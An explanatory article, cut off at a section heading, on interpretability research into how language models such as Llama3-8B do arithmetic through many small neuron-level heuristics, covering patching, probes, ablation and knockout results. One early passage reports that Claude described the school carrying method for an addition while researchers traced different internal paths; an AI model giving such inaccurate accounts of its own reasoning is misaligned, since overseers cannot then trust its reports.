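# Bag-of-heuristics accounts of arithmetic in language models

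## What does it mean to do arithmetic with heuristics instead of an algorithm?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given "226 – 68 =", such a model will often continue with "158", although nobody programmed it to subtract. Whatever procedure produces 158 lies in the billions of numerical weights set during training. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer such procedures. Arithmetic is a good test case because every question has one right answer and people already know several ways to reach it. One proposal from this research is that language models do arithmetic by adding up the effects of many small numerical rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by following a single procedure.

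### Three ways to answer "226 – 68 ="

The simplest way to answer an arithmetic problem is to recall the answer. If "226 – 68 = 158" appeared in its training text, a model could have stored the answer with the question. A table of stored answers needs a separate entry for every pair of numbers. For whole numbers from 0 to 300, subtraction alone has 45,451 pairs whose result is not negative, and the table can't supply an answer for any pair missing from it.

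Column subtraction, the method children learn at school, needs no table of that size. To work out 226 – 68, the child starts with the units column. Because 6 is less than 8, the child borrows ten and writes 16 – 8 = 8. The tens column now holds 1 instead of 2, which is less than 6, so the child borrows again and writes 11 – 6 = 5. The hundreds column is left with 1, so the answer is 158. The steps come in a fixed order because the tens digit depends on whether the units column borrowed. The same few steps work for any two numbers of any length. "Algorithm" here means one set of ordered steps, with shared intermediate values, that covers every input.

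A heuristic narrows down the possible answers without determining the exact one. Suppose three rules apply to "226 – 68 =". One adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number that ends in 8, and the third to every number from 130 to 160. Then 158 gets three points, while 148, 155 and 168 get two each, so the right answer scores highest even though no single rule picks it out. The rules can apply in any order, and none depends on another's output. But if the third rule fails to apply, 158, 168 and 178 tie, and the choice among them is a guess.

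All of these methods give 158, so a correct answer does not show which one a model used, and asking the model does not settle it either. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked the company's model Claude how it had added 36 and 59. Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, but the researchers had traced two parallel paths inside the network, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit.

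The transformer architecture does not rule out something close to the school method. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2024) studied a one-layer network that had learned to add whole numbers. They found that it processed individual digits in separate streams and used different algorithms for different digit positions. It is still unclear what a general-purpose model learns when sums are a tiny part of its training text.

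### The bag-of-heuristics claim

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argue that a model solves a two-number problem using a small share of its neurons, each of which fires on a simple numerical pattern. Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern, and the correct answer scores highest because many of these small increases add up on it. They write that models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". The mechanism is between the two, since the model has memorised the rules but combines them afresh for each problem.

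The evidence comes from Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, all of which process a number such as 226 as one unit. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that process one digit at a time might work differently, since the methods taught in school work on separate digits.

The finding concerns answers that models of about 6 to 70 billion parameters give in one forward pass, a single run of the network from the prompt to the next piece of text. It does not imply a limit on models that write out their reasoning and use tools. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics.

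### How a transformer handles the prompt

All four models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in a way suited to finding their mechanisms. Each model first splits the text into tokens, the units it reads and writes. Llama3-8B has one token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so "226 – 68 =" becomes four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign.

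The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each of the four positions then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the final stream at a position is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added. A layer can remove earlier content only by adding the negative of that content.

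In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, and neurons in the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), also called the feed-forward layer, transform the information within a single position. The model predicts the answer from the last position, the equals sign. The token "=" itself carries no information about 226 or 68, so attention heads have to copy that information to the last position before any neuron there can respond to the two numbers together.

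After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at the equals sign into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation. Apart from a rescaling step, the conversion is linear, so anything a component adds to the residual stream adds a definite amount to each logit. The points in the toy example above represent these amounts.

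The last step, from logits to probabilities, is not linear. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. A small increase in a logit can therefore decide the answer when two candidates are close, but has almost no effect otherwise.

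### Neurons as keys and values

A single MLP neuron can hold a rule such as "if the result lies between 150 and 180, favour those numbers". The idea goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who described each neuron as a pair of vectors. The key determines which inputs the neuron fires on. The value is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires. Leaving out a constant term, the output of an MLP layer with *n* neurons is

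MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the layer's input vector at one position, kᵢ is the key of neuron *i* and vᵢ is its value. The product x · kᵢ is large when the input matches the key. In the simplest case, the function f turns negative matches into zero. The result, aᵢ, is the neuron's activation, the only part of each term that changes with the prompt. The Llama3 models compute the activation by multiplying two matches together instead of using one. The sum keeps the same form, but the activation can be negative, so the neuron can subtract its value vector.

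Geva and colleagues tested this description on ordinary text in a 16-layer model. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, such as fragments that end in a time range. The values were harder to interpret. In the lower layers, a value's top-ranked token almost never matched the word that followed its key's top fragment. The match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

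Their results on how neurons combine are more relevant to arithmetic. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. The layer adds up these neurons' contributions, and even for ordinary prose, in at least 68% of cases the sum's top token was not the top token of any single neuron.

Nikankin and colleagues took a scheme used for words and applied it to numbers. In layer 24 of Llama3-8B, for instance, they found a neuron that fires on subtraction prompts whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as "226 – 68 =". Its value vector raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Neurons that fire on a simple numerical pattern like this are called heuristic neurons. There are several types, and some respond to only one of the two numbers in the prompt.

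Researchers disagree about whether single neurons are the right thing to study. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, hold that a neuron typically does several unrelated jobs, and they replace neurons with "features", more interpretable units learned by a second network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that plain MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the units of sparse autoencoders, a common tool for extracting features. The dispute was still going on in October 2026, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports. The arithmetic claim requires only that a heuristic neuron's pattern hold steady across arithmetic prompts, though the neuron may do something quite different in other text.

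### How researchers test a mechanism

A pattern in a neuron's activity is by itself weak evidence that the network uses that pattern, because a neuron might fire on results between 150 and 180 without influencing the answer. Four methods help to identify which patterns affect the answer.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activity. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and token position to pick the correct answer out of 1,000 possible numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to read, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov, who co-wrote the arithmetic paper, treats this gap as a main limitation of probing in the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Probes can also memorise their training examples. One check is to shuffle the labels and see whether the probe still scores well, and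 linear probes tend to do better on this check than more complex ones.

Activation patching goes further because it changes the computation. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and saves the activity of every component, then runs "226 – 68 =" with one component's activity replaced by its saved activity. If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the component matters for the answer. Patching shows that a component causes part of the difference between the model's outputs on two prompts, but it can't detect anything the prompts share. If the second prompt were "90 – 40 =", for example, patching would miss a component that only registers the minus sign. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the direction of the swap also matters. Putting activity from the other prompt into the original run tests whether a component is necessary, while the reverse swap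 tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer.

Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher sets a component's activity to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measures how much the model's performance drops. The average is usually the better choice, since zero is arbitrary and may put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. Ablation shows that the model depends on a component, but not what the component computes, and a small drop does not prove that the component does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which are normally inactive and start working when others are removed. In one study they made up for about 70% of the missing effect. A bag of heuristics would raise a similar difficulty, since a dozen neurons may favour 158 and removing one would barely change the output.

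Faithfulness applies ablation to everything except a chosen part of the model. The part is a circuit, a subset of components that is supposed to account for the model's behaviour on one task. For a circuit *c*, Nikankin and colleagues compute

F(c) = (NL(c) – NL(∅)) / (NL(M) – NL(∅))

where NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. NL(c) is its value when only the circuit works normally and every other component is stuck at its average. NL(∅) is the value with all components at their averages, and NL(M) is the value for the intact model, which is 1 whenever the model answers correctly. If NL(∅) were 0.4 and NL(c) were 0.94, the faithfulness would be 0.54 / 0.6, or 0.9.

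In that example, the circuit would get the problem wrong because the correct answer would not have the highest logit. High faithfulness shows that a circuit preserves most of the correct answer's score on the tested prompts, but it does not show whether the circuit is the smallest possible or how it works. If the circuit consists of whole layers, high faithfulness is equally compatible with column subtraction and a bag of rules, so we would have to examine the neurons to tell which one it uses.

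## What did researchers find when they opened up Llama3-8B?

Nikankin and colleagues first tested which whole layers and attention heads matter for arithmetic, then examined single neurons. They did most of this work on Llama3-8B and repeated the main steps on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

### Models and prompts

The four models had no special training in arithmetic, because the aim was to see what ordinary training on text produces. Every prompt puts one of the four basic operators between two whole numbers from 0 to 300, called operands, as in "226 – 68 =". Division means integer division, so the right answer to "45 ÷ 4 =" is 11. The answer must be a single token, which rules out negative results, as well as results above about 1,000 for the Llama3 models and about 520 for the other two. The prompts contain no worked examples, because examples may cause a model to use extra components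 unrelated to calculation.

The models differ widely in accuracy. Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions right. Llama3-70B does at least as well on everything except division, where it scores 73%. Pythia-6.9B gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and GPT-J gets 23% and 9%. These two weaker models score higher on division, at 75% and 64%, but half of the division prompts have the answer 0.

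Nikankin and colleagues used 100 prompts per operator to find the circuit and another 100 to test it. They kept only prompts that the model answers correctly. This removes noise, but also means the results for subtraction in Pythia-6.9B describe a few lucky or easy cases. The evidence from the Llama3 models is much more informative because they usually get the answer right.

### Measuring the effect of a component

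The search used activation patching on one MLP layer or one attention head at a time. The researchers drew the second prompt at random, requiring only that its result differ. Because the two prompts could have different operators, such as "226 – 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", the test also detects components that carry the operator.

If *r* is the original answer (158) and *r′* the answer to the second prompt (38), the effect of the replacement is

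E(r, r′) = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) – P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) – P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

P is a token's probability before the replacement, and P\* is its probability afterwards. The first term grows when the replacement makes 38 more probable, and the second grows when it makes 158 less probable. Suppose patching one head raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of 158 from 0.90 to 0.60. The first term is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, the second is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, and the effect is 1.25.

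Both terms measure relative change, so a tiny rise in the probability of a very unlikely answer can produce a large effect. In the example, most of the 1.25 comes from a rise of two percentage points. This could distort the ranking of components, but Nikankin and colleagues repeated the measurement with logits instead of probabilities and found that the same components ranked highest.

### How the numbers reach the equals sign

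The formula comes from Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), who also first outlined the circuit in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They gave GPT-J questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" and patched one MLP or attention layer at a time, at a single token position. Three places stood out: the first MLP layer at the two numbers, attention layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and the MLP layers around layer 20 at the last token. This suggested that the early layers process each number at its own position, attention then carries the information to the end of the prompt, and the later MLPs compute the result.

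Stolfo and colleagues showed that the late MLPs carry the result of the calculation, rather than just passing the operands along. They compared pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component between such questions should change the output if the component carries the operands, which differ, but should change almost nothing if it carries the result. In GPT-J, the MLPs in the second half of the network accounted, at the last token, for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs (on a logarithmic scale) when the answers differed, but only 4.4% when they matched. The attention layers had much the same effect in both cases. Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA with extra arithmetic training showed similar drops.

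Stolfo and colleagues treated each attention layer as one unit. Nikankin and colleagues examined the heads individually in Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, with 32 heads in each. They found that very few of these 1,024 heads mattered for arithmetic, while most of the MLP layers did.

The first MLP layer adds information about each number to its token's representation. It treats the token 68 the same way wherever it appears, because Llama3-8B uses word order only in attention and no important head has yet moved information between the operands and the operator. About 1% of the layer's neurons are enough for the circuit to work, and each adds some fact about the number. Neuron 7101 fires on numbers above 100, neuron 8969 on numbers that end in 8, and neuron 6206 on numbers near 17 and near 170, which begin with the same digits.

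Three attention heads then do most of the copying for all four operators. Head 21 in layer 16 attends from the equals sign to the first operand, head 13 in layer 15 to the second operand, and head 2 in layer 2 to the operator. Each head delivers information about one token only, so information about the two operands is first combined at the equals sign. Nikankin and colleagues tested this because 68 comes after 226, so earlier attention could have combined the two at the second operand and left a partial result there. They blocked all earlier attention into the position each head reads from, and the circuit worked as well as before.

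Addition, subtraction and division need six heads each, including these three. Multiplication needs 20, spread over layers 2 to 22, and it is not clear why. A circuit containing the MLP layers and all 22 heads used for any operator has an average faithfulness of 0.96. When the circuit keeps only the heads for one operator, its faithfulness is 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction, 0.96 for division and 0.90 for multiplication.

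Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, arrived at a similar picture of Llama3-8B by a different method. Instead of patching one component at a time, they shut down whole routes of communication:

1. In layers 0 to 14, they replaced each token's vector with its average over many prompts that have the same token in the same place. The vector for 68 kept whatever the model had worked out about 68 but lost every trace of 226.
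2. In layers 15 and 16, they let the last token read from all the others. The other tokens could no longer read from each other.
3. From layer 17 on, they cut off the last token too, except for its access to the marker at the start of the text.

On problems that the full model got right, with operands up to 100, the restricted model was also correct 98.7% of the time for subtraction, 88.7% for division, 85.4% for addition and 71.0% for multiplication. This is a stricter test than comparing logits, because only a correct answer counts.

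The two operand-copying heads are in the two layers that have to stay open. Layer 2, which contains the operator head, doesn't have to stay open because Mamidanna and colleagues averaged only over prompts with the same operator, so the averages preserved what that head had copied. The low score for multiplication also makes sense if multiplication depends on heads in many layers.

The researchers had developed the method on sums of three numbers, where the restricted model kept 99.5% of the correct answers. A model that added the first two numbers at the second number's position before adding the third would have failed, because the restriction erases that subtotal. Llama3-8B evidently doesn't need it and can combine the three numbers at the last token, in the second half of the network.

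### Where the answer becomes readable

Nikankin and colleagues used linear probes to find roughly when the answer appears in Llama3-8B. They could read the correct answer with high accuracy only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 on. The circuit consists almost entirely of MLPs from that layer on, so they are the obvious candidates for writing the answer. The pattern is similar in the other models, where the answer becomes readable from layer 39 of 80 in Llama3-70B, layer 14 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 17 of 28 in GPT-J.

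In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) trained their own probes on Llama3-8B. Probe accuracy first exceeds 50% at layer 19 and peaks at 92.4% at layer 29. We would expect this gradual rise over a dozen or so layers if many neurons in many layers each contributed a little. But an ordered procedure with one step per layer could also produce it, so we can't tell from the probe results which explanation is right.

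### Two hundred neurons per layer

An MLP layer in Llama3-8B has more than 14,000 neurons. Nikankin and colleagues patched them one at a time at the equals sign and ranked them by their average effect, separately for each operator. Most had almost no effect. The researchers then kept only the highest-ranked neurons in layers 16 to 31 and fixed all the others in those layers at their average activation. With 200 neurons kept per layer, roughly 1.5% of each layer, faithfulness remained high and the model could still answer correctly. Each operator thus has its own circuit of 3,200 neurons, 200 in each of 16 layers.

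These circuits partly overlap. For any two operators, an average of 54% of the neurons that belong to at least one of the circuits belong to both, a measure called intersection over union. The overlap ranges from 52.3% for addition and division to 55.8% for addition and subtraction. For two circuits of 3,200 neurons each, 54% works out to about 2,240 shared neurons, or 70% of each circuit, which leaves roughly 1,000 neurons in each that the other does not use. Because of these differences, Nikankin and colleagues analysed the neurons of each operator separately.

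At least in GPT-J, much of the machinery used for arithmetic is specific to calculation rather than to numbers in general. Stolfo and colleagues had earlier ranked the 4,096 dimensions of layer 19's output, not the neurons inside the layer, by how much they mattered for each of several tasks. Arithmetic with digits and arithmetic with number words ("two plus three") shared 50% of their top 400 dimensions. The overlap between arithmetic and finding a number already stated in the prompt was only 22% or 23%, even though both tasks output a number. The overlap between arithmetic and answering factual questions was 9% to 10%, about what two random rankings would give.

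### Direct and indirect heuristics

To see what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues recorded its activation at the equals sign for every pair of operands and plotted the values on a grid, with one operand on each axis. Many of the important neurons produce easily recognisable patterns. A neuron that responds to the size of one operand produces a stripe parallel to an axis. One that responds to the size of a sum or difference produces a diagonal band, because pairs with the same result lie on the same diagonal. The layer-24 neuron for subtractions with results from 150 to 180, number 12439, produces a diagonal band.

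The grid shows only when a neuron fires. To see how it then affects the answer, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the neuron's value vector into logits as if it were the model's final output. This ranks all the number tokens by how much the neuron raises their logits.

Researchers compared neurons' activations with their value vectors and found two kinds of neuron. A direct heuristic neuron's activation depends on both operands, and its value vector promotes numbers that could be the result. An indirect heuristic neuron's activation depends on only one operand, and its value vector often seems to hold information for later layers instead of possible answers.

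Neuron 1463 in layer 17 implements an indirect heuristic. It responds to additions in which an operand leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5, meaning that it ends in 2 or 7. The numbers the neuron raises most include 542, 792 and 372. These end in 2, as the operand might, but the sum could end in any digit. Another indirect neuron, number 360 in layer 16, responds to subtractions whose second operand ends in 8, such as "226 – 68 =". It raises 369, 271 and 761, which have no visible connection with the prompt. A later neuron could combine "the second operand ends in 8" with "the first operand ends in 6" to raise results that end in 8. Nobody has traced this particular chain, but indirect heuristics would be useless if later neurons didn't combine them in some similar way.

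Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as an unordered combination. Indirect heuristics add some order, since their output has to pass through later neurons before it can affect the answer. The published examples fit this, as the clearest indirect heuristics come from layers 16 and 17, where the important neurons begin, while nearly all of the neurons whose top numbers plainly match their pattern come from layer 21 or later.

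### Five types of heuristic

Nikankin and colleagues looked through the patterns and identified five types. For each type, the table gives one neuron from Llama3-8B and the first four of the numbers that its value vector raises most.

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example | Numbers it raises most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | layer 31, neuron 9208, addition: result from 240 to 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
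| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | layer 30, neuron 9988, multiplication: result divisible by 13 | 585, 936, 546, 637 |
| Digit pattern | an operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | layer 31, neuron 2919, addition: result has 6 as its tens digit | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| Identical operands | the two operands are equal | layer 30, neuron 8806, subtraction | 0, 000, 00, 006 |
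| Multi-result | the result belongs to a small set of unrelated numbers | layer 24, neuron 9306, division: result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 | 8, 446, 770, 7 |

The researchers varied a setting for every heuristic type except identical operands. For range heuristics, they varied the interval, using lengths of 10, 30, 50 and 100 for addition, subtraction and multiplication, and lengths of 2, 10 and 100 for division, where most results are small. The intervals overlap, so a single neuron can match several of them.

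Each modulo heuristic is defined by a divisor and a remainder. The divisors are 2 through 9, 11, 13 and 15. No neuron matched 12, 14 or anything from 16 up. The neuron for multiples of 13 matches its label well, since all ten of the numbers it raises most are multiples of 13. Neuron 1647 in layer 29 is labeled "result divisible by 8" for subtraction, and its top ten numbers, beginning with 192, 384 and 288, are all multiples of 16.

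The list omits the divisor 10 because the remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, which the digit patterns cover. A digit pattern has three places, any of which can be left open to match any digit, and shorter numbers are padded with leading zeros. For example, the pattern "1.2" matches every three-digit number that begins with 1 and ends in 2, such as 102 and 112.

An identical-operands neuron can be useful because equal operands determine some answers. Any number minus itself is 0, and the subtraction neuron in the table raises several spellings of 0. The multi-result type exists only for division. To find a neuron's set of results, the researchers looked at the prompts whose answers it raises most and checked whether two to four results accounted for most of them. This type is the least tidy. Of the first four numbers that the example neuron raises, only 8 and 7 belong to its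 set.

Some types are much more common than others. Naganna and colleagues applied the same scheme to neurons in Llama3-8B that are important for a calculation whether it appears as a plain sum, as Python code or as a word problem. For plain addition, these neurons had 808 labels for digit patterns in the result, 596 for remainders of the result and 387 for ranges of the result. Labels for the operands were much rarer, with 222 for digit patterns and 167 for ranges. Nearly four in five labels concerned the result. These are counts of labels, and a neuron can have several, but they suggest that most of the neurons in the second half of the network respond to properties of the answer.

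### How the neurons got their labels

With 3,200 neurons for each operator and hundreds of possible settings, nobody could label every neuron by eye. Nikankin and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that takes one neuron and one candidate heuristic and decides whether they match. They illustrate it with neuron 2850 in layer 29 and the heuristic "the result of the addition lies between 150 and 180". The steps are:

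1. Record the neuron's activation on every addition prompt, which gives a grid with one cell for each pair of operands.
2. Use the logit lens to find out how much the neuron's value vector raises each number from 0 to 999.
3. Make a second grid that holds, for each pair of operands, the logit of that pair's correct answer. The cells for 1 + 150 and 2 + 149 both contain the logit of 151.
4. Multiply the two grids cell by cell. The product shows how much the neuron contributes to the correct answer on each prompt.
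5. List all the prompts that fit the candidate heuristic, and call their number *k*.
6. List the *k* prompts to which the neuron contributes most.
7. Count the prompts that are on both lists and divide by *k*. If the score is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

For an indirect heuristic, the algorithm skips steps 2 to 4 and ranks the prompts by activation alone, because the value vector of such a neuron doesn't have to point to the answer.

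The multiplication in step 4 makes the test for direct heuristics more demanding, because a prompt ranks highly only if the neuron both fires on it and raises its answer. A neuron might fire on exactly the prompts with results from 150 to 180 but raise numbers in the 400s. Judged on activation alone, it would pass as a detector of that range, yet it would not help the model answer those prompts.

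The threshold is strict in this case. With operands from 0 to 300, there are 90,601 addition prompts, and 5,146 of them have a result between 150 and 180. To get the label, a neuron must have at least 3,088 of these among its own top 5,146 prompts. A neuron unrelated to the heuristic would have about 290, or 6%. The threshold is much easier to reach for a broad pattern such as "the first operand is even", which half of all prompts fit.

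Nikankin and colleagues had no independent list of correct labels, so they chose a threshold of 0.6 by estimating by hand how many false matches and missed matches different thresholds produced. At that setting, the algorithm gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator. The other 9%, nearly 300 neurons per operator, have patterns the researchers could not describe. One of them, neuron 14024 in layer 22, matters for addition, but the numbers it raises most are 844, 839 and 568.

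A neuron can have several labels that all describe the same effect. Neuron 9208 in layer 31, which promotes numbers around 255, is labelled as a detector of results from 240 to 270, of results from 250 to 300 and of results with 5 as the tens digit. All three labels roughly describe the same peak around 255. A label means only that a neuron's behaviour resembles a rule closely enough. Ablation is needed to show whether the model depends on that neuron for the prompts the rule covers.

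### How the rules add up to 158

The toy example of rules that each give a point to 158 can now use the types above. A remainder rule takes the place of the rule for numbers from 130 to 160, so the three rules are:

- the result lies between 150 and 180;
- the result ends in 8;
- the result leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3.

The first rule belongs to neuron 12439 in layer 24. The other two, a digit pattern and a modulo heuristic, are invented for illustration.

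Of the numbers from 0 to 999, the first rule raises 31, the second 100 and the third 333. Added together, they give scores like these:

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 178 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 155 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 128 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 150 | yes | no | no | 1 |
| 200 | no | no | yes | 1 |

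Only 158 gets all three points. Last digits repeat every 10 numbers and remainders after division by 3 repeat every 3, so the combination repeats every 30. The numbers that satisfy both rules are 8, 38, 68, 98, 128, 158, 188 and so on, and only 158 lies between 150 and 180. The range rule gives the rough size of the answer, and the other two pick out the exact number within that range. How a single neuron can detect that a result ends in 8 before the model has produced it depends on how the model represents numbers, possibly as positions on circles.

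The example also suggests why the model might need so many neurons. Forty-four other numbers get two points, only one fewer than 158. Suppose that six neurons implement each rule, that each neuron adds 0.5 to the logits of the numbers that fit, and that all the numbers from 0 to 999 start with equal logits. Then the logit of 158 rises by 9, and the logits of the 44 other numbers rise by 6. A lead of 3 makes 158 about 20 times as probable as any one of them, but because there are 44, its own probability is only about 24%. With twelve neurons for each rule, the lead doubles to 6 and the probability of 158 rises to about 90%.

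## How strong is the evidence that these neurons produce the answers?

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Llama3-8B relies on its labelled neurons by setting the activations of groups of them to zero and counting how many prompts the model still answered correctly.

### The two knockout experiments

The first experiment tested one heuristic at a time. For a rule such as "the first operand is even", the researchers drew 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that don't, all of which the model had answered correctly. They then disabled every neuron labelled with that rule. If the label is right, accuracy should fall more on the prompts that fit the rule than on the others, and for most heuristics it did. Accuracy on the fitting prompts started at 95% and fell by 29 percentage points on average.

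The model still solved about two-thirds of these prompts. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. First, some heuristics have low recall, meaning that their neurons don't activate on many of the prompts the label covers. The labelling threshold allows this, since a neuron can miss two-fifths of a heuristic's prompts and still get the label. Second, each prompt depends on several unrelated heuristics, so when one is removed, the others still promote the correct answer.

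The second reason follows from the bag-of-heuristics account, but it also makes it hard for the first experiment to count against it. A large drop would support the account, while a small one could be put down to the remaining rules. The second experiment avoided this problem by removing many of the relevant rules at once. For each prompt, the researchers used the operands and the correct answer to work out which heuristics should apply, then knocked out the neurons that best matched those heuristics, up to a set number. For comparison, they knocked out the same number of neurons drawn at random from heuristics that the prompt does not fit. With "226 – 68 =", the first group could include the neuron for results from 150 to 180, and the second a neuron for results from 240 to 270.

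Accuracy fell far more when the researchers removed the matching neurons. The same happened in the other three models, and the effect was stronger in Llama3-70B than in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J. This is the best evidence in the paper that the labels are meaningful, because the researchers could use them to predict which neurons a particular answer depends on.

However, this comparison was a fairly weak test. The researchers label a direct heuristic neuron by measuring how much it promotes the correct answer, so they had partly chosen the matching neurons for the effect that the knockout removes. Many of the comparison neurons were probably almost inactive on the prompt, so switching them off would change little. A stronger test would compare the matching neurons with unlabelled neurons that are just as active. The experiment shows that the answer depends on the matching neurons' contributions,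 but it is weaker evidence that the rules describe what those neurons do.

### Smaller groups of neurons

Two later studies found very large effects with far fewer neurons. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied addition of numbers up to 999 in Llama3-8B. They used activation patching to pick the 320 neurons in layers 16 to 31 with the largest effect, a tenth as many as in Nikankin and colleagues' circuit. Knocking out these neurons cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while knocking out 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%.

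Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, needed only 28 neurons, all in layer 18 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. They first located the directions in the residual stream that carry the answer, then looked for neurons whose value vectors point in those directions. Knocking out the 28 cut accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Keeping the 28 and knocking out the layer's other 14,000 or so neurons left accuracy at 86%. Most of this smaller loss came from sums of two large numbers, so the set probably omits some neurons that help with size.

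Two of these neurons allow an unusually clean test of a single rule. Neuron 10297 responds to odd sums and neuron 1712 to sums of two even numbers, and they push the output in opposite directions. Feucht and colleagues tested them on questions such as "what month is six months after August?", which the model answers by adding 6 and 8 and then converting 14 to February. Without the two neurons, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours, whose numbers have the wrong parity. Removing a parity rule from a bag of heuristics should have this effect, because the rule helps separate 14 from 13 and 15.

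Removing only 28 neurons from layer 18 should not lower accuracy by 71 percentage points if thousands of neurons each make a small, independent contribution. Neurons in later layers probably use layer 18's output, so the knockout also deprives them of input. If so, the dependence on later neurons already seen in indirect heuristics may be widespread.

### Why some answers are wrong

A model that relies on a collection of rules should make errors that an exact procedure would not, so wrong answers are another way to test the account. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong, and considered two explanations for the errors.

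The prompts the model answered wrongly had more associated neurons on average than the ones it answered correctly, which is evidence against the explanation that too few heuristics apply to them. This is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the account, in which every matching neuron contributes to the right answer, so more neurons should make a correct answer more likely. The operators may explain the difference. The model gets multiplications wrong far more often than additions, so the two groups of prompts could contain different mixtures of operators, with different numbers of neurons matching each.

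The other explanation was that the matching neurons contribute too little to the correct answer, either because they fail to fire on the prompt or because their value vectors give that answer too little weight. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues summed all the heuristic neurons' contributions to the correct answer's logit. The total was slightly higher for prompts the model answered correctly. They conclude that the model fails mainly because these neurons promote the right answer too weakly.

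A slight difference between two groups of 50 is weak evidence for that conclusion. The measurement also leaves out competing answers, although the model outputs whichever number has the highest logit. A neuron that raises the logit of 158 because the number ends in 8 also raises those of 148 and 168, so the total for 158 could be high on a prompt where the total for 168 is even higher. The gap between the correct answer's total and its closest competitor's would be more informative than the total alone.

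There is better evidence that a model's activity often contains information about the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, which reads numbers one digit at a time. They chose 800 problems so that the model got half wrong, and trained probes on its activity at the equals sign to read the first digit of the correct sum. In the late layers, several kinds of probe were right more than 90% of the time, about as often as probes trained to read the digit the model would write.

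A probe that recovers the correct sum could be doing the addition itself. To check, Sun and colleagues also probed for the operands, and could already read their digits at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy. The correct sum became readable only much later, so access to the operands was not enough for the probes to work it out. The researchers still think the probes are more likely refining partial, noisy information that the model fails to turn into the right output, and they don't claim that the model holds a clean copy of the answer. This fits the idea that the correct answer gets some support in the model but a wrong answer gets more.

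Feucht and colleagues found that some of the model's errors on month questions arose after the addition. They took the model's internal state on questions it had answered wrongly, such as "what month is twenty months after October?", and inserted the part that carries the result into an ordinary addition prompt. In 63% of cases, the model then wrote the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. It had added 20 and 10 correctly but failed to convert 30 to June.

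### How the heuristics develop during training

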